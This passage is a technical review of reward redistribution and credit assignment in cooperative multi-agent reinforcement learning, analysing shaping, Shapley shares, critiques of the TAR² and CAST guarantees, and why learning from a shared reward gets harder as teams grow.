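The least-squares fits showed that, in the two-step version of the example, a reward model whose input includes whether the door is open can reproduce all four returns in infinitely many ways. To compare them, let c now be a bonus that the model adds to the hidden −1 for pressing and subtracts at step 2. The model assigns c − 1 to pressing, 10 − c to going through the open door, −c to waiting at the open door, and 0 to everything else.

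Several of the rules for choosing a division amount to choosing c. The table gives their choices when both agents play at random.

| Rule | c | Press | Go, door open | Wait, door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden step rewards | 0 | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| Exact fit with the least variance within episodes | 3 | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| Exact fit with the smallest squared rewards | 11/3 | 8/3 | 19/3 | −11/3 |
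| Zero expected future reward, as in RUDDER | 5 | 4 | 5 | −5 |
| All of the return to agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | −10 |

These divisions differ only by a potential-based shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here γ = 1, and the potential Φ is c when the door is open and 0 in every other situation, including the start and the end. Pressing opens the door, so the term is +c. Both actions at step 2 leave the open-door situation, so the term is −c for either one.

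Shaping accounts for all of the freedom in the team's step rewards, at least if a step's reward depends only on the situation, the joint action and the next situation. Suppose two such reward functions give every episode the same total, and let f be their difference, which sums to 0 over any complete episode. From any situation s in the middle of an episode, f must have the same total over every continuation, because otherwise two episodes with the same beginning would have different sums. Call that total −Φ(s). The value of f for the step from s to s′ is the total from s minus the total from s′, which is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A dataset of returns therefore leaves one free number for each situation that an episode can pass through between its start and its end.

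*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that such a term never changes a single agent's optimal policy, and that other additions can change it unless more is known about the task. Devlin and colleagues recount a well-known failure with a reward that lacked this form. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to ride a simulated bicycle from one point to another and added a bonus for every step on which the bicycle stayed upright, but the agent learned to ride in circles. A potential can't produce this behaviour when γ is 1, because the rewards it adds over any loop back to the same situation add up to zero.

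Shaping can still speed up learning. Devlin and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that a learner with a fixed potential behaves exactly like an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates equal that potential. In the door example, giving the reward c in advance is like starting with the guess that an open door is worth c.

### When every agent receives the whole team reward

Two reward functions are return-equivalent if their totals match on every trajectory. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used this idea to show that RUDDER leaves a single learner's optimal policies unchanged, and Xiao and colleagues extended it to teams whose agents have partial observations. They proved that two tasks have the same optimal joint policies if they differ only in their rewards and those rewards are return-equivalent.

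The theorem holds because each joint policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities in both tasks. These probabilities depend on the agents' policies, the transitions and the observations, and changing the rewards affects none of these. Each trajectory also has the same return in both tasks, so each joint policy has the same expected return and the best joint policy is unchanged. The rewards may depend on the whole history, so the theorem doesn't require the return to be a sum of simple step rewards.

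By this result, the best team policy stays the same as long as every agent trains on the full stream of team rewards, as in AREL. Agent 1 then counts the reward for going through the door as part of its own return, so if agent 2 goes, pressing is worth (c − 1) + (10 − c) = 9 to agent 1 for any c.

For a learned model, the theorem applies only if the regression error is zero. AREL's variance penalty can keep the error above zero. With a penalty weight of 20 and random play, the fitted rewards for opening the door and going through summed to 4.45 instead of 9. Suppose agent 1 has a third option, a side job that gives the team 5 whatever agent 2 does. The model can fit this return perfectly, without incurring a penalty, by assigning 2.5 to each step. The fitted rewards are then higher for the side job (5) than for opening the door and going through (4.45), although the true returns are 5 and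 9.

Mixing in the original reward, as Xiao and colleagues do, would narrowly prevent this mistake. With their StarCraft setting of α = 0.8, pressing and going totals 0.8 × 4.45 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.36. The fit would also improve if agent 2 learned to go through the open door before agent 1 gave up pressing, because the returns after a press would vary less.

If the fitted total is inexact but within ε of the true return for every possible trajectory, the best policy for the fitted rewards falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε. In the door example, the largest error is 4.55, so the bound allows a loss of 9.1, which is too large for the bound to be useful. A low training loss also doesn't show that ε is small, because it averages over episodes the agents have already played. A policy that exploits an error in the model may produce episodes unlike any of them.

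The theorem and the training also differ in how they treat discounting. Xiao and colleagues define the return with a discount factor γ, but their regression fits the undiscounted sum of rewards, so an exact fit is return-equivalent only if γ is 1. Suppose one plan returns 10 and another 9, both at the end of 100 steps. If a redistribution leaves the 10 at the last step but moves the 9 to the first, then with γ = 0.99 the better plan is worth 3.7 to the learner and the worse plan 9. The shaping formula avoids this distortion by discounting the potential of the next situation.

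The theorem also compares totals over whole episodes, while most learning algorithms judge an action by the rewards from that step onward. They leave out earlier rewards because they assume the action can't have affected them. This assumption can fail if the reward model has access to the end of the episode. Suppose an agent's last action makes the return either 10 or 5. If the return is 10, the model assigns 9 to earlier steps and 1 to the last step. If the return is 5, it assigns all 5 to the last step. Both episode totals are correct, but the better action earns 1 and the worse one earns 5. This is a good reason to hide future steps from a reward model, as AREL's mask is meant to do.

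RUDDER satisfies both requirements even with poor predictions, as long as γ is 1 and every agent gets the full stream. Its potential is the predicted return, which depends only on what has happened so far, and the correction at the last step makes up any difference between the predicted and true returns. Bad predictions can therefore slow learning without changing which joint policy has the highest total.

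### Equilibria and the end of the episode

Preserving the best policy doesn't ensure that the agents find it. Under the shared return, the door example has two Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In one, the agents press and go, for a return of 9. In the other, they idle and wait, for a return of 0. This second outcome is an equilibrium because pressing alone would lower the return to −1 and going alone would leave it at 0.

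Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping keeps all the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent task, even if each agent has a different potential. Each agent must receive the shaping term in addition to its original reward. The intermediate potentials cancel as before, so if the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping adds the same amount to an agent's return from a given start, whichever policy it chooses. Shaping therefore doesn't affect how much an agent gains or loses by changing only its own policy.

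Devlin and colleagues stress that shaping can still change which joint policy the agents learn, for better or worse. A high potential for the open door encourages agent 1 to keep pressing while agent 2 learns to go, which leads the team towards the equilibrium at 9. A negative potential would discourage pressing and make the equilibrium at 0 more likely, though both equilibria exist in either case.

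The potential can change during training. Devlin and colleagues explain that the guarantee still holds if the algorithm calculates a state's potential on entering it and reuses that value on leaving. In tasks that end, the final state of every episode must also have a potential of zero. They prefer to meet this requirement by adding one last move to an absorbing state. The move earns no reward from the environment, but its usual shaping term subtracts any remaining potential.

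If the door's potential remained at c after step 2, agent 1 would keep a bonus of c for every press. With c above 1, it would press even if agent 2 always waited, and the team would lose 1 each time. The same condition also matters for TAR².

### When each agent receives only its own payment

Methods such as STAS and LaRe train each agent on its own rewards. In the door example, agent 1 then gets c − 1 for pressing, and agent 2 gets the rewards for step 2. Agent 2 has the right incentive for every c, because at an open door it gets 10 more for going than for waiting. Agent 1 presses only if c is greater than 1. If c is less than 1, the team gets 0 instead of 9, even though the divided rewards add up exactly to the return in every episode.

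Of the five rules in the table, only the hidden step rewards cause this failure. They are the task's true rewards in the sense that they show when the team loses reward for the switch and when it collects the prize. But agent 1 takes the loss and agent 2 collects the prize, so even a perfectly accurate model of the step rewards gives agent 1 a reason to idle.

For the team, c is a potential that the reward model adds at step 1 and subtracts at step 2. When the agents train separately, c is added to agent 1's reward and subtracted from agent 2's. The two terms cancel in the sum of their rewards but not in either agent's own rewards, so the shaping theorem does not cover their separate incentives.

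Setting c = 10p gives agent 1 the right incentive, where p is the probability that agent 2 goes. An open door adds 10p to the team's return on average, so agent 1 receives 10p − 1 for pressing, which is the average effect of its press on the team's return. RUDDER sets c this way when its predictions are accurate. More generally, if only one agent acts at each step, the change in the team's expected return is, on average, that agent's advantage. A policy gradient that uses this change as the reward moves in the same direction on average as one that uses the team's return.

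She and colleagues report that in earlier work, shared rewards tended to make agents lazier and purely individual rewards tended to make them selfish. They suggest balancing the two by tuning λ, which weights predictions of individual returns against predictions of the team's return in their model's training loss. In their demonstration, two agents move along a line of 13 positions and collect coins. A coin gives the team 0.25 if one agent reaches it alone and 1 if both reach it together.

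If each agent gets half of a jointly collected coin, it earns 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 for collecting one alone, so the agents' interests don't conflict with the team's in this task. They would conflict if a joint coin were worth only 0.4, because each agent's half would be 0.2. An agent that had reached a coin would then earn more by taking it alone than by waiting a moment for its partner, but the team would lose 0.15.

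### Shares that add up and incentives that align

Difference rewards keep each agent's incentives aligned with the team's, but they don't generally sum to the team reward. We can use the version of the door example in which the agents act at the same time to check whether a method could have both properties.

A payment passes on the full effect of agent i's choice if it has the form

G_i(a) = G(a) − h_i(a_−i),

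where G is the team reward and h_i can depend on everyone's action except agent i's. Difference rewards have this form. If the payments to n agents must also sum to G, then

(n − 1) G(a) = Σ_i h_i(a_−i).

The team reward must therefore be a sum of terms, each of which ignores at least one agent. With two agents, the value of agent 2's choice can't depend on agent 1's. The door example fails this test because going adds 10 after a press and nothing after idling. With three or more agents, some interaction is possible. For example, a team reward for each pair of agents that meets would pass, since each term involves only two agents. The door with twenty switches fails because its reward depends on all twenty agents together.

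Fixed fractions also meet both demands. If agent 1 always gets 40% of the return and agent 2 always gets 60%, the shares sum to the return and each agent does best when the team does. But scaling the return does not reduce the relative noise from the other agent, so the shares do not show which agent was responsible for the result.

Shapley values vary with the agents' contributions and sum to the total, but they don't always give the right incentives. They do when the prize is 10, because agent 1's share is 4 for pressing while agent 2 goes and 0 for idling. If the prize is only 1.5, pressing and going still gives the team 0.5, which is better than nothing. But agent 1's marginal contribution is −1 if it arrives first and 0.5 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is −0.25, and an agent trained on that share learns to idle.

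The reason is that half of the share describes a situation that isn't happening, in which agent 1 opens the door and nobody goes through. For two agents, with a reward of 0 when both do their default actions, training on exact Shapley shares makes both climb the function

½ [ G(a_1, a_2) + G(a_1, default) + G(default, a_2) ].

When one agent changes its choice, its share changes by the same amount as this function. The joint choice that maximizes the function is therefore always stable, but it may not maximize G. With a prize of 1.5, the function equals −0.25 when agent 1 presses and agent 2 goes, and 0 when agent 1 idles, whatever agent 2 does.

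Economists study a related problem in firms, where workers share the output but each bears the cost of their own effort. A worker chooses the efficient amount of effort only if each extra unit of output raises that worker's pay by one unit. But if the shares add up to the output, the workers have only one extra unit to divide among them. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that, under standard smoothness conditions, no division of the full output makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

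A training algorithm can give agents rewards that add up to more than the team's return, because the rewards are only numbers in an update rule. For example, it can give difference rewards of 9 and 10 for a return of 9. Making the rewards add up exactly to the return is a convenient way to fit a model to the returns, but it isn't a reason to expect good behaviour from agents that each train on their own reward.

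### TAR²'s guarantee

Kapoor and colleagues claim that TAR² preserves the optimal policy no matter how inaccurate its network is, because the shares it assigns always add up to the return. They support this with two arguments, one about reward shaping and one about policy gradients.

The shaping argument has three steps:

1. Each agent trains on the original team reward plus its own share r(i, t).
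2. Each share is a difference of potentials. Agent i's potential is R(τ) times the sum of its combined weights, w(t) · w(i, t), up to that point in the episode.
3. Adding a difference of potentials leaves the optimal policies and Nash equilibria unchanged.

In the first step, each agent gets the whole return plus a share, which is different from a plain division of the return. The argument fails even if one accepts this reward. The potential in the second step is the running total of what agent i has received. Every sequence of rewards is the sequence of changes in its own running total, so the argument would show that no added reward can change the optimal policy, not even the bonus that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles.

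The missing condition is that the total a potential adds to an episode must not depend on the agent's choices, although the potential itself can depend on more than the current situation. But TAR²'s potential ends at agent i's full share of the return, which depends on those choices. Resetting the potential to zero after the last step would restore the guarantee by subtracting that whole share.

The second argument claims that an agent's share and the team's return push its policy in the same direction. Let δ(τ) be the fraction of the return that agent k receives over a whole episode, which lies between 0 and 1. Agent k's expected payment is then

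E[ δ(τ) R(τ) ],

and up to here the argument is correct. Kapoor and colleagues go on to treat the gradient of this quantity as a constant δ_k times the gradient of E[R(τ)]. That would be right if δ(τ) were the same in every episode. But the fraction varies with the trajectory and sits inside the average, so it can change which actions look better.

A game with one step shows the effect. Both agents choose A or B, and the weights split each reward as follows.

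| Choices (agent 1, agent 2) | Team reward | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B, A | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| A, B | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are valid, since they split every reward either 50–50 or 80–20. The team does best when both agents choose A. But if agent 2 chooses A, agent 1 gets 7.2 for choosing B and 5 for choosing A. Adding the whole team reward, as in the first step of the shaping argument, still gives agent 1 more for choosing B (9 + 7.2 = 16.2) than for choosing A (10 + 5 = 15). The best joint policy is therefore no longer a Nash equilibrium under either reward.

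The gradients also point in opposite directions. Suppose that agent 2 chooses A with probability p. If agent 1 chooses A instead of B, the expected team reward rises by 9 − 8p, which is always positive. Agent 1's own expected share changes by 1.8 − 4p, which is negative whenever p is above 0.45. If the two agents use the same policy network, as similar agents often do, training on shares leads them to choose A with probability 0.45. The team then earns about 6.5 on average instead of 10. If the team reward is added to each agent's share, they choose A with probability 0.9 and the team earns about 9.7. Agents with separate policies could instead settle on one choosing A and the other B, which earns the team 9.

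The revised presentation of TAR² separates the network's raw scores from the normalisation but still claims equivalence to valid shaping at any level of accuracy. The game uses only the reward formula and a permissible set of weights, so it contradicts this claim regardless of the proof. A valid guarantee would need a different reward or some restriction on the weights.

If every agent received the same fraction of the return in every episode, and only the way that share was split across time steps varied, each agent's total would rise and fall with the team's. This would preserve the best team policy only for a learner that judges each action by the whole episode's total. A learner that counts rewards only from the current step onward could still prefer a worse last action, because TAR²'s weights depend on how the episode ends.

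TAR² may still usually learn good policies. If its network gives each agent a nearly constant fraction of the return, the distortion is small. The experiments can show how well the learned weights work in particular games, but normalisation alone doesn't guarantee that they leave the best team policy unchanged.

### What CAST can recover

CAST is designed to find the individual rewards that generated the return, instead of choosing a convenient division. Zhang and colleagues support this with an identifiability result, a proof that enough data determine the hidden quantities. They assume that the learner has the joint state, all the actions and the return, and that the function mixing individual rewards into the team reward is invertible. They also make two standard assumptions about the network of causes and effects that produces the data. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent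 of everything that isn't one of its effects, given its direct causes. Under faithfulness, the data contain no other independences, such as those that arise when two effects happen to cancel exactly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that these assumptions make it possible to recover the masks and, up to an invertible transformation, the individual rewards. Their proof first recovers the transformed rewards, then relates the remaining problem to nonlinear independent component analysis, a technique for recovering hidden sources from their mixtures.

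The first stage of the proof has a problem because c is free. In the door example, the divisions with c = 0 and c = 5 both fit CAST's model without mixing, so the data can't distinguish them. Agent 2's rewards for going through the open door, waiting at it and acting at a shut door are 10, 0 and 0 in the first division, and 5, −5 and 0 in the second. No function turns the first list into the second, because it would have to turn 0 into both −5 and 0. Therefore, none of the transformations that the proposition allows can relate the two divisions.

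The masks have the same problem. Suppose that at step 1 agent 1 can also switch on a lamp that has no effect on the return. When agent 1 switches it on, a model could add 3 to agent 1's reward and subtract 3 from agent 2's reward at the next step. Every return would still be correct, but agent 2's mask would now have to include the lamp.

Zhang and colleagues' faithfulness assumption may exclude the door example, because the press completely determines whether the door is open, and such fixed relationships often create the extra independences that faithfulness forbids. But a little randomness doesn't remove the model's freedom to add and subtract c. Suppose a press opens the door to a random width, while idling always leaves it shut. The model can still add c for every press and subtract c for every door that is open at all. To rule this out, the proposition would need an assumption about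 how widely the transitions vary.

With enough variation, this freedom disappears, except for a constant that can move between the two steps. Suppose the door opens nine times in ten after a press and one time in ten after idling. The model must now fit episodes in which agent 1 presses and the door stays shut, which return −1, and episodes in which it idles and the door opens anyway. If step rewards can depend only on the current state and the actions, they reproduce all the returns only when pressing earns exactly 1 less than idling.

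This unique answer is bad for the team if agent 1 trains on it alone. The team's return is 8 on average when agent 1 presses and agent 2 goes, and 1 when agent 1 idles and agent 2 goes. Agent 1's own reward is still higher for idling, because it includes the immediate penalty for pressing but not the better chance that pressing gives agent 2. Recovering individual rewards correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that they give agents the right incentives.

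Zhang and colleagues address incentives in a second proposition, which compares the recovered rewards with the true individual rewards. It states that an increasing, invertible transformation of an agent's rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is correct for a single choice with a certain outcome, but it fails when rewards add up over time. Suppose one plan earns 0 and then 3, while another earns 2 and then 2. The second plan is better, by 4 to 3. Cubing every reward, an increasing and invertible transformation, makes the first plan better, by 27 to 16. The recovered rewards need the right relative sizes as well as the right order to preserve the optimal policy in general.

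## Why learning gets harder as agents are added

A way of dividing the return among agents can give each agent the right incentives and still be too hard to learn. The team can learn only from the episodes it has played, and each episode provides a single reward, no matter how many agents took part.

Chen and colleagues saw the effect of this when they compared STAS with QMIX, COMA and SQDDPG on two tasks, using teams of 3, 6 and 15 agents. In cooperative navigation, the agents spread out to cover as many landmarks as there are agents, and lose reward for colliding. In predator-prey, they chase prey that follow a fixed policy. Both tasks gave reward only at the end of the episode. After every 100 training episodes, Chen and colleagues paused learning and averaged the agents' reward over 50 test episodes. QMIX, COMA and SQDDPG did worse than STAS, and their results varied more as the team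 grew.

Chen and colleagues suggest that, without intermediate rewards, each agent's contribution is much harder to judge in a larger team. They offer this as a likely reason that learning gets harder as agents are added, but they did not test it.

### Delay or team size?

To separate the effect of team size from that of the delayed reward, the same methods would have to be run at each team size with a reward after every step. Both tasks can provide such rewards, but Chen and colleagues report no such runs. Another of their tests shows that the delay can severely impair learning even with two agents. The agents, Alice and Bob, must fetch keys to open each other's rooms before they can reach a treasure. COMA's success rate was zero, and QMIX improved slightly and then got worse. SQDDPG eventually succeeded in about 65% of episodes, compared with nearly 90% for STAS.

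The navigation task also changes as the team grows, because more agents mean more landmarks and more possible collisions. Scores for different team sizes are therefore on different scales. In a version with a reward at every step, MADDPG scored −363 with 3 agents and −6,490 with 15, so the same percentage difference between runs would be about 18 times larger in raw score for the larger team.

Those scores come from an experiment in *PIC* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2019), the closest thing to the missing comparison. MADDPG's critic takes the agents' observations and actions as input in one long list with a fixed order. *PIC* replaces it with a permutation-invariant critic, whose output stays the same if identical agents swap places in the list. The table gives average scores over five runs in cooperative navigation.

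| Agents | Ordinary critic | Permutation-invariant critic | How much worse the ordinary critic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −356 | 2% |
| 6 | −3,943 | −3,383 | 17% |
| 15 | −6,490 | −1,999 | 225% |
| 30 | −20,722 | −11,363 | 82% |
| 100 | −128,100 | −71,495 | 79% |
| 200 | −502,349 | −436,215 | 15% |

The difference with 3 agents could be due to chance, but the differences in all the larger teams are statistically significant. An ordinary critic can therefore start to underperform somewhere between 3 and 15 agents, even when no reward is delayed. But the gap doesn't keep widening as agents are added. In a task where agents push a ball together, it was 10% with 3 agents, 40% with 6 and 12% with 30.

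So these methods can fail in a team of two when the reward is delayed, and a related method can do worse in larger teams even without a delay. How much delay and team size each contributed to the results of Chen and colleagues is unknown.

### How many episodes a shared reward requires

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a shared reward makes large teams expensive to train, whatever the algorithm. Their example has only one step. Each of n agents chooses between two actions, one of which is right for that agent, and the team's reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. To be sure of coming within 0.05 of a perfect score, a learner that sees only this fraction needs at least

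m = (0.32n − ln 4) / ln(n + 1)

episodes.

The proof counts the policies that the learner could end up with:

1. The reward has n + 1 possible values, so m episodes can produce at most (n + 1)^m different sequences of rewards. A learner that makes no random choices always draws the same conclusion from the same sequence. It therefore has at most (n + 1)^m possible final policies.
2. Now let a coin toss decide which action is right for each agent. Any particular policy is right for half the agents on average. The probability that it is right for at least 90% of them is no more than e^(−0.32n).
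3. Multiplying these two numbers gives an upper limit on the probability that any of the possible final policies is that good. As long as the limit is below 1/4, there must be some assignment of right actions that defeats the learner.

With 100 agents, the probability in the second step is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Six episodes can lead to about a trillion different final policies, so the learner has at most a 1.3% chance of ending up with a good one. The formula gives 6.6, so the learner needs at least 7 episodes. For 1,000 agents, the formula gives about 46. Making random choices doesn't help the learner, because the same argument applies to each string of random numbers it might use.

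The growth is slightly slower than linear because of the logarithm. Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights that learn from one total reward per day, and estimate that learning would take around 100,000 days. Their formula guarantees a minimum of only about 2,780 days, or between seven and eight years.

A coarser reward increases the minimum number of episodes needed. If the team learned only whether it had won or lost, each episode would have two possible outcomes instead of n + 1. The same counting then gives a minimum of about 44 episodes for 100 agents and 460 for 1,000.

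Delaying the reward also raises the minimum number of episodes. Suppose 100 agents play this game for 25 steps per episode. If they see the reward after every step, the 7 trials they need fit into one episode. If they see only the sum over all 25 steps, which has 2,501 possible values, they need at least 4 episodes.

However, the theorem is of little use for small teams. Its formula gives 1.2 episodes for 15 agents and a negative number for 3, so it can't explain why QMIX, COMA and SQDDPG performed poorly in teams of that size. The formula gives the minimum for the best possible learner, and practical algorithms need far more data.

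The theorem applies to methods that redistribute rewards. STAS and AREL calculate their credits from the same reward totals that every other learner receives, so they can't get below this minimum. Getting below it requires additional information about the agents' individual contributions.

Bagnell and Ng showed that if each agent in their game sees whether its own choice was right, the team needs only two episodes, one for each action, however many agents it has. If rewards are random, the number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of n, the number of agents. The probability that an estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of observations, so a few more episodes are enough to keep all n estimates accurate at once.

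They also proved this logarithmic growth for tasks with many steps, provided that each agent's next state depends on only a few neighbours. The learner must know which agents these neighbours are, and its exploration must regularly produce every combination of their states. If each of B neighbours is in any given state with probability at least ρ, a particular combination may have a probability as low as ρ^B. When ρ is 0.1 and B is 5, that combination occurs about once in 100,000 attempts. The difficulty of learning therefore depends much more on the size of a neighbourhood than on the number of agents.

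Bagnell and Ng also ran the comparison with up to 400 agents. The right action earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the wrong one with probability 0.2. A learner given the individual rewards learned faster than one that estimated them from the totals by least squares. A policy gradient trained on the totals did significantly worse than both, which suggests that the usual algorithms don't use all of the little information a total contains.

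### Noise from teammates

Learning from a team's total reward is slow even in small teams because the total also varies with the other agents' contributions. Suppose the total is the sum of independent contributions from N agents, all with the same variance. The variance of the total is then N times that of a single contribution, so the correlation between an agent's contribution and the total is 1/√N.

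Suppose each agent chooses at random between an action that adds 1 to the total reward and one that subtracts 1. The agent compares the average total after each of its two actions. These averages should differ by 2, but chance variation in its teammates' choices can hide the difference. After about 4(N − 1) episodes, the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. If the agents act for 25 steps and see only the sum, that sum combines 25N contributions instead of N.

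| Agents | Correlation, reward at every step | Episodes needed | Correlation, one reward after 25 steps | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.12 | 296 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 20 | 0.08 | 596 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 56 | 0.05 | 1,496 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 116 | 0.04 | 2,996 |

These figures count the episodes one agent needs to evaluate one action at one step. The effects of delay and team size multiply. Going from 3 agents to 15 adds 48 episodes when the reward comes at every step, and 1,200 when it comes only at the end. This would fit the pattern Chen and colleagues observed, although contributions in their tasks are neither equal nor independent.

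Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, studied the same noise in policy gradient methods. They compared two ways of estimating the gradient for one agent. The centralised estimate multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's action by the value of the joint action. The decentralised estimate uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates might do. Both are right on average, but the centralised one also varies with the teammates' choices. Kuba and colleagues proved that its extra variance is at most

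(N − 1) (εB)² / (1 − γ²),

where B is the largest possible size of the log-probability gradient and ε is the largest advantage that any agent's action can have, given what the others do.

This limit on the variance grows linearly with the number of agents, but the actual variance may be smaller. The variance does grow linearly when the agents' contributions are independent and the team's reward is their sum. If the reward is instead the average of the contributions, each agent's ε and the extra variance both shrink as the team grows. However, the agent's own effect on the reward shrinks just as fast, so learning is no easier.

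An appendix to Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, makes a stronger claim, that the variance of an agent's update grows approximately linearly with the size of the team. The argument splits the team's advantage into a part due to the agent and a part due to everyone else. It then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the variance of the whole is at most

(√Var(own part) + √Var(others' part))².

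An upper limit can't show that anything grows, and this one doesn't include the number of agents. How the variance changes as agents are added depends on how the teammates' contributions vary together. If 14 teammates make independent contributions, each with a variance of 1, their combined contribution has a variance of 14. If their contributions are always identical to one another, the variance is 196, and if they split into two groups of seven whose contributions cancel, it is 0. Linear growth is a reasonable claim for independent teammates, but Kapoor and colleagues didn't prove it for teams in general.

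A direct measurement in one game supports roughly linear growth in the variance of gradient estimates. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) used a one-step game in which each of N agents sends a unit of demand to one of N resources, and all of them share the cost of congestion. The game is simple enough that they could calculate the exact gradient and measure how far the estimates scattered around it. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. That is 640 times the variance for 300 times as many agents, slightly more than linear growth. Because the game has only one step, delay did not contribute to this increase.

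The number of episodes needed to learn can also grow much faster than linearly with the number of agents. In the example of the door with twenty switches, each additional switch doubles the wait for an episode in which a given agent's choice makes any difference.

### Where QMIX, COMA and SQDDPG run into trouble

QMIX uses one error signal to assign credit across both time steps and agents. Bootstrapping carries the final reward back through the episode, so in a 25-step episode, 24 of the 25 training targets contain no reward, only another estimate. Each error also trains every agent's network. The mixing weights can make the error larger for one agent than for another, but it starts as one number for the whole team, so QMIX can distinguish the agents' contributions only by learning from many situations in which they acted differently.

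QMIX's exploration adds noise to this comparison, because each agent sometimes picks an action at random. If each agent does so 5% of the time, a team of 3 makes about 4 random choices in 25 steps and a team of 15 makes about 19, all of which affect the return the team learns from.

Errors in the agents' scores can also accumulate. QMIX builds its targets from each agent's highest score, which the network tends to have overestimated. If two actions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the higher score is too high by 0.56s on average. When the team's value is a plain sum, as in VDN, the average excess is 1.7s for 3 agents and 8.5s for 15. QMIX's mixing network changes the size of the excess but can't reverse its sign, because a higher score never lowers the team's value. An overestimate can pass from step to step back to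 the start of the episode when the only reward comes at the end, whereas a reward at every step would make part of each target a real observation.

COMA differs because its formula handles teammates' noise well. In the simultaneous version of the door example, the formula halves the variance of agent 1's learning signal under random play, from 12.5 to 6.25. Kuba and colleagues proved that the extra variance of COMA's estimate is at most (εB)²/(1 − γ²), which does not depend on the number of agents. Here, ε and B now refer only to the agent that is learning.

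This result assumes that the critic's values are exact, so COMA's trouble in larger teams probably comes from errors in the critic. The critic has to learn how much difference one agent's action makes, and this difference becomes a smaller part of what it predicts as the team grows. If all actions contribute equally and independently over 25 steps, a single action accounts for 1.3% of the variance in the return of a team of 3, but only 0.27% in a team of 15. A critic that left out the action's effect would have almost the same training loss as one that estimated it correctly, yet COMA's advantage consists entirely of that effect. Errors that shift the values of all the agent's actions equally don't affect the advantage, because they cancel in the subtraction.

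Kuba and colleagues note that COMA still has high variance in practice. They point to situations where one agent can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action, which makes that agent's advantages very large. They propose a different baseline that weights each action's value by the squared size of its log-probability gradient, so unlikely actions count for more than they do in COMA. This baseline improved both COMA and a multi-agent version of PPO in StarCraft battles and simulated robot tasks. But it reduces only the variance that comes from the agent's own choice of action, and it needs an accurate critic too.

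SQDDPG averages an agent's contribution over coalitions of its teammates, and the number of coalitions doubles with every new agent. An agent can join 4 coalitions in a team of 3, 32 in a team of 6, and 16,384 in a team of 15. Sampling makes this growth less of a problem, because the error of the average depends on how many samples are taken and how much their values vary. If an agent contributes about the same to every coalition, five samples from 16,384 coalitions can be as accurate as five from 32.

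Sampling works badly when an agent's contribution depends on nearly all the others being present. If every agent must press a switch, an agent adds something only when it joins last. With five samples, SQDDPG would miss that case 13% of the time in a team of 3 and 71% of the time in a team of 15. The sampling errors also add up during training, which compares the sum of all the agents' shares with a target. If the errors are independent, the variance of this sum is five times as large in a team of 15 as in a team of 3.

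Training constrains only the sum of the shares, so the network's estimates for partial teams also have more room for error as the number of such teams grows.

The number of coalitions can't be the whole explanation, because STAS samples from the same 16,384 coalitions and still did best with 15 agents. Chen and colleagues found that three samples are nearly enough, but they tested this with only 3 agents, where there are four coalitions to sample from. Unlike SQDDPG, STAS also divides the return over time and trains its policies with PPO, and either difference could account for its advantage. No experiment has isolated any of these mechanisms for QMIX, COMA or SQDDPG under an episodic reward.

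### What makes large teams manageable

The calculations above treat every agent as a separate unknown, but many teams have a structure that reduces the number of unknowns, so learning need not fail in large teams.

Agents of the same kind can share one policy network. Suppose, in the earlier example of actions that add or subtract 1, that the same action is right for everyone. A simple policy gradient computes each agent's update by multiplying the team's total by 1 if the agent took the right action and by −1 if it took the wrong one. For an agent with its own policy, this update has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(N − 1), so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.71 in a team of 3 and 0.27 in a team of 15. With a shared policy, the updates from all N agents add up to the square of the team's total. This sum has a mean of N and a standard deviation of √(2N(N − 1)), so the ratio is 0.87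 for 3 agents and 0.73 for 15, and it never falls below 0.71.

In this example, sharing keeps learning from getting harder as agents are added because there is only one thing to learn. It would not help in Bagnell and Ng's game, where each agent has its own correct action and no observation indicates what that action is.

A critic can use the same kind of symmetry. Liu and colleagues trained teams of up to 200 agents with a permutation-invariant critic. Going from 8 agents to 100 increased its trainable parameters from about 40,000 to 46,000, while the ordinary critic's grew from 44,000 to 413,000. The ordinary critic's prediction error also rose relative to the new critic's as agents were added. Training the ordinary critic on the same data with the agents in shuffled order didn't help much and sometimes made its results worse, so the symmetry had to be built into the network.

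Another kind of structure is local interaction. Jing, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value-Functions*, describe a team with three graphs, which show whose state affects whose, who can observe whom, and whose behaviour affects whose reward. They use these graphs to work out which agents' rewards each agent can influence, and train it on the value of those rewards alone. Its policy gradient is exactly the same as with the whole team's value, but the estimate is less noisy because it leaves out irrelevant agents. If nearly every agent influences every other, there are no irrelevant agents to leave out, so Jing and colleagues offer an approximation that ignores an agent's effects on distant teammates. Including fewer agents saves resources but makes the approximation less accurate.

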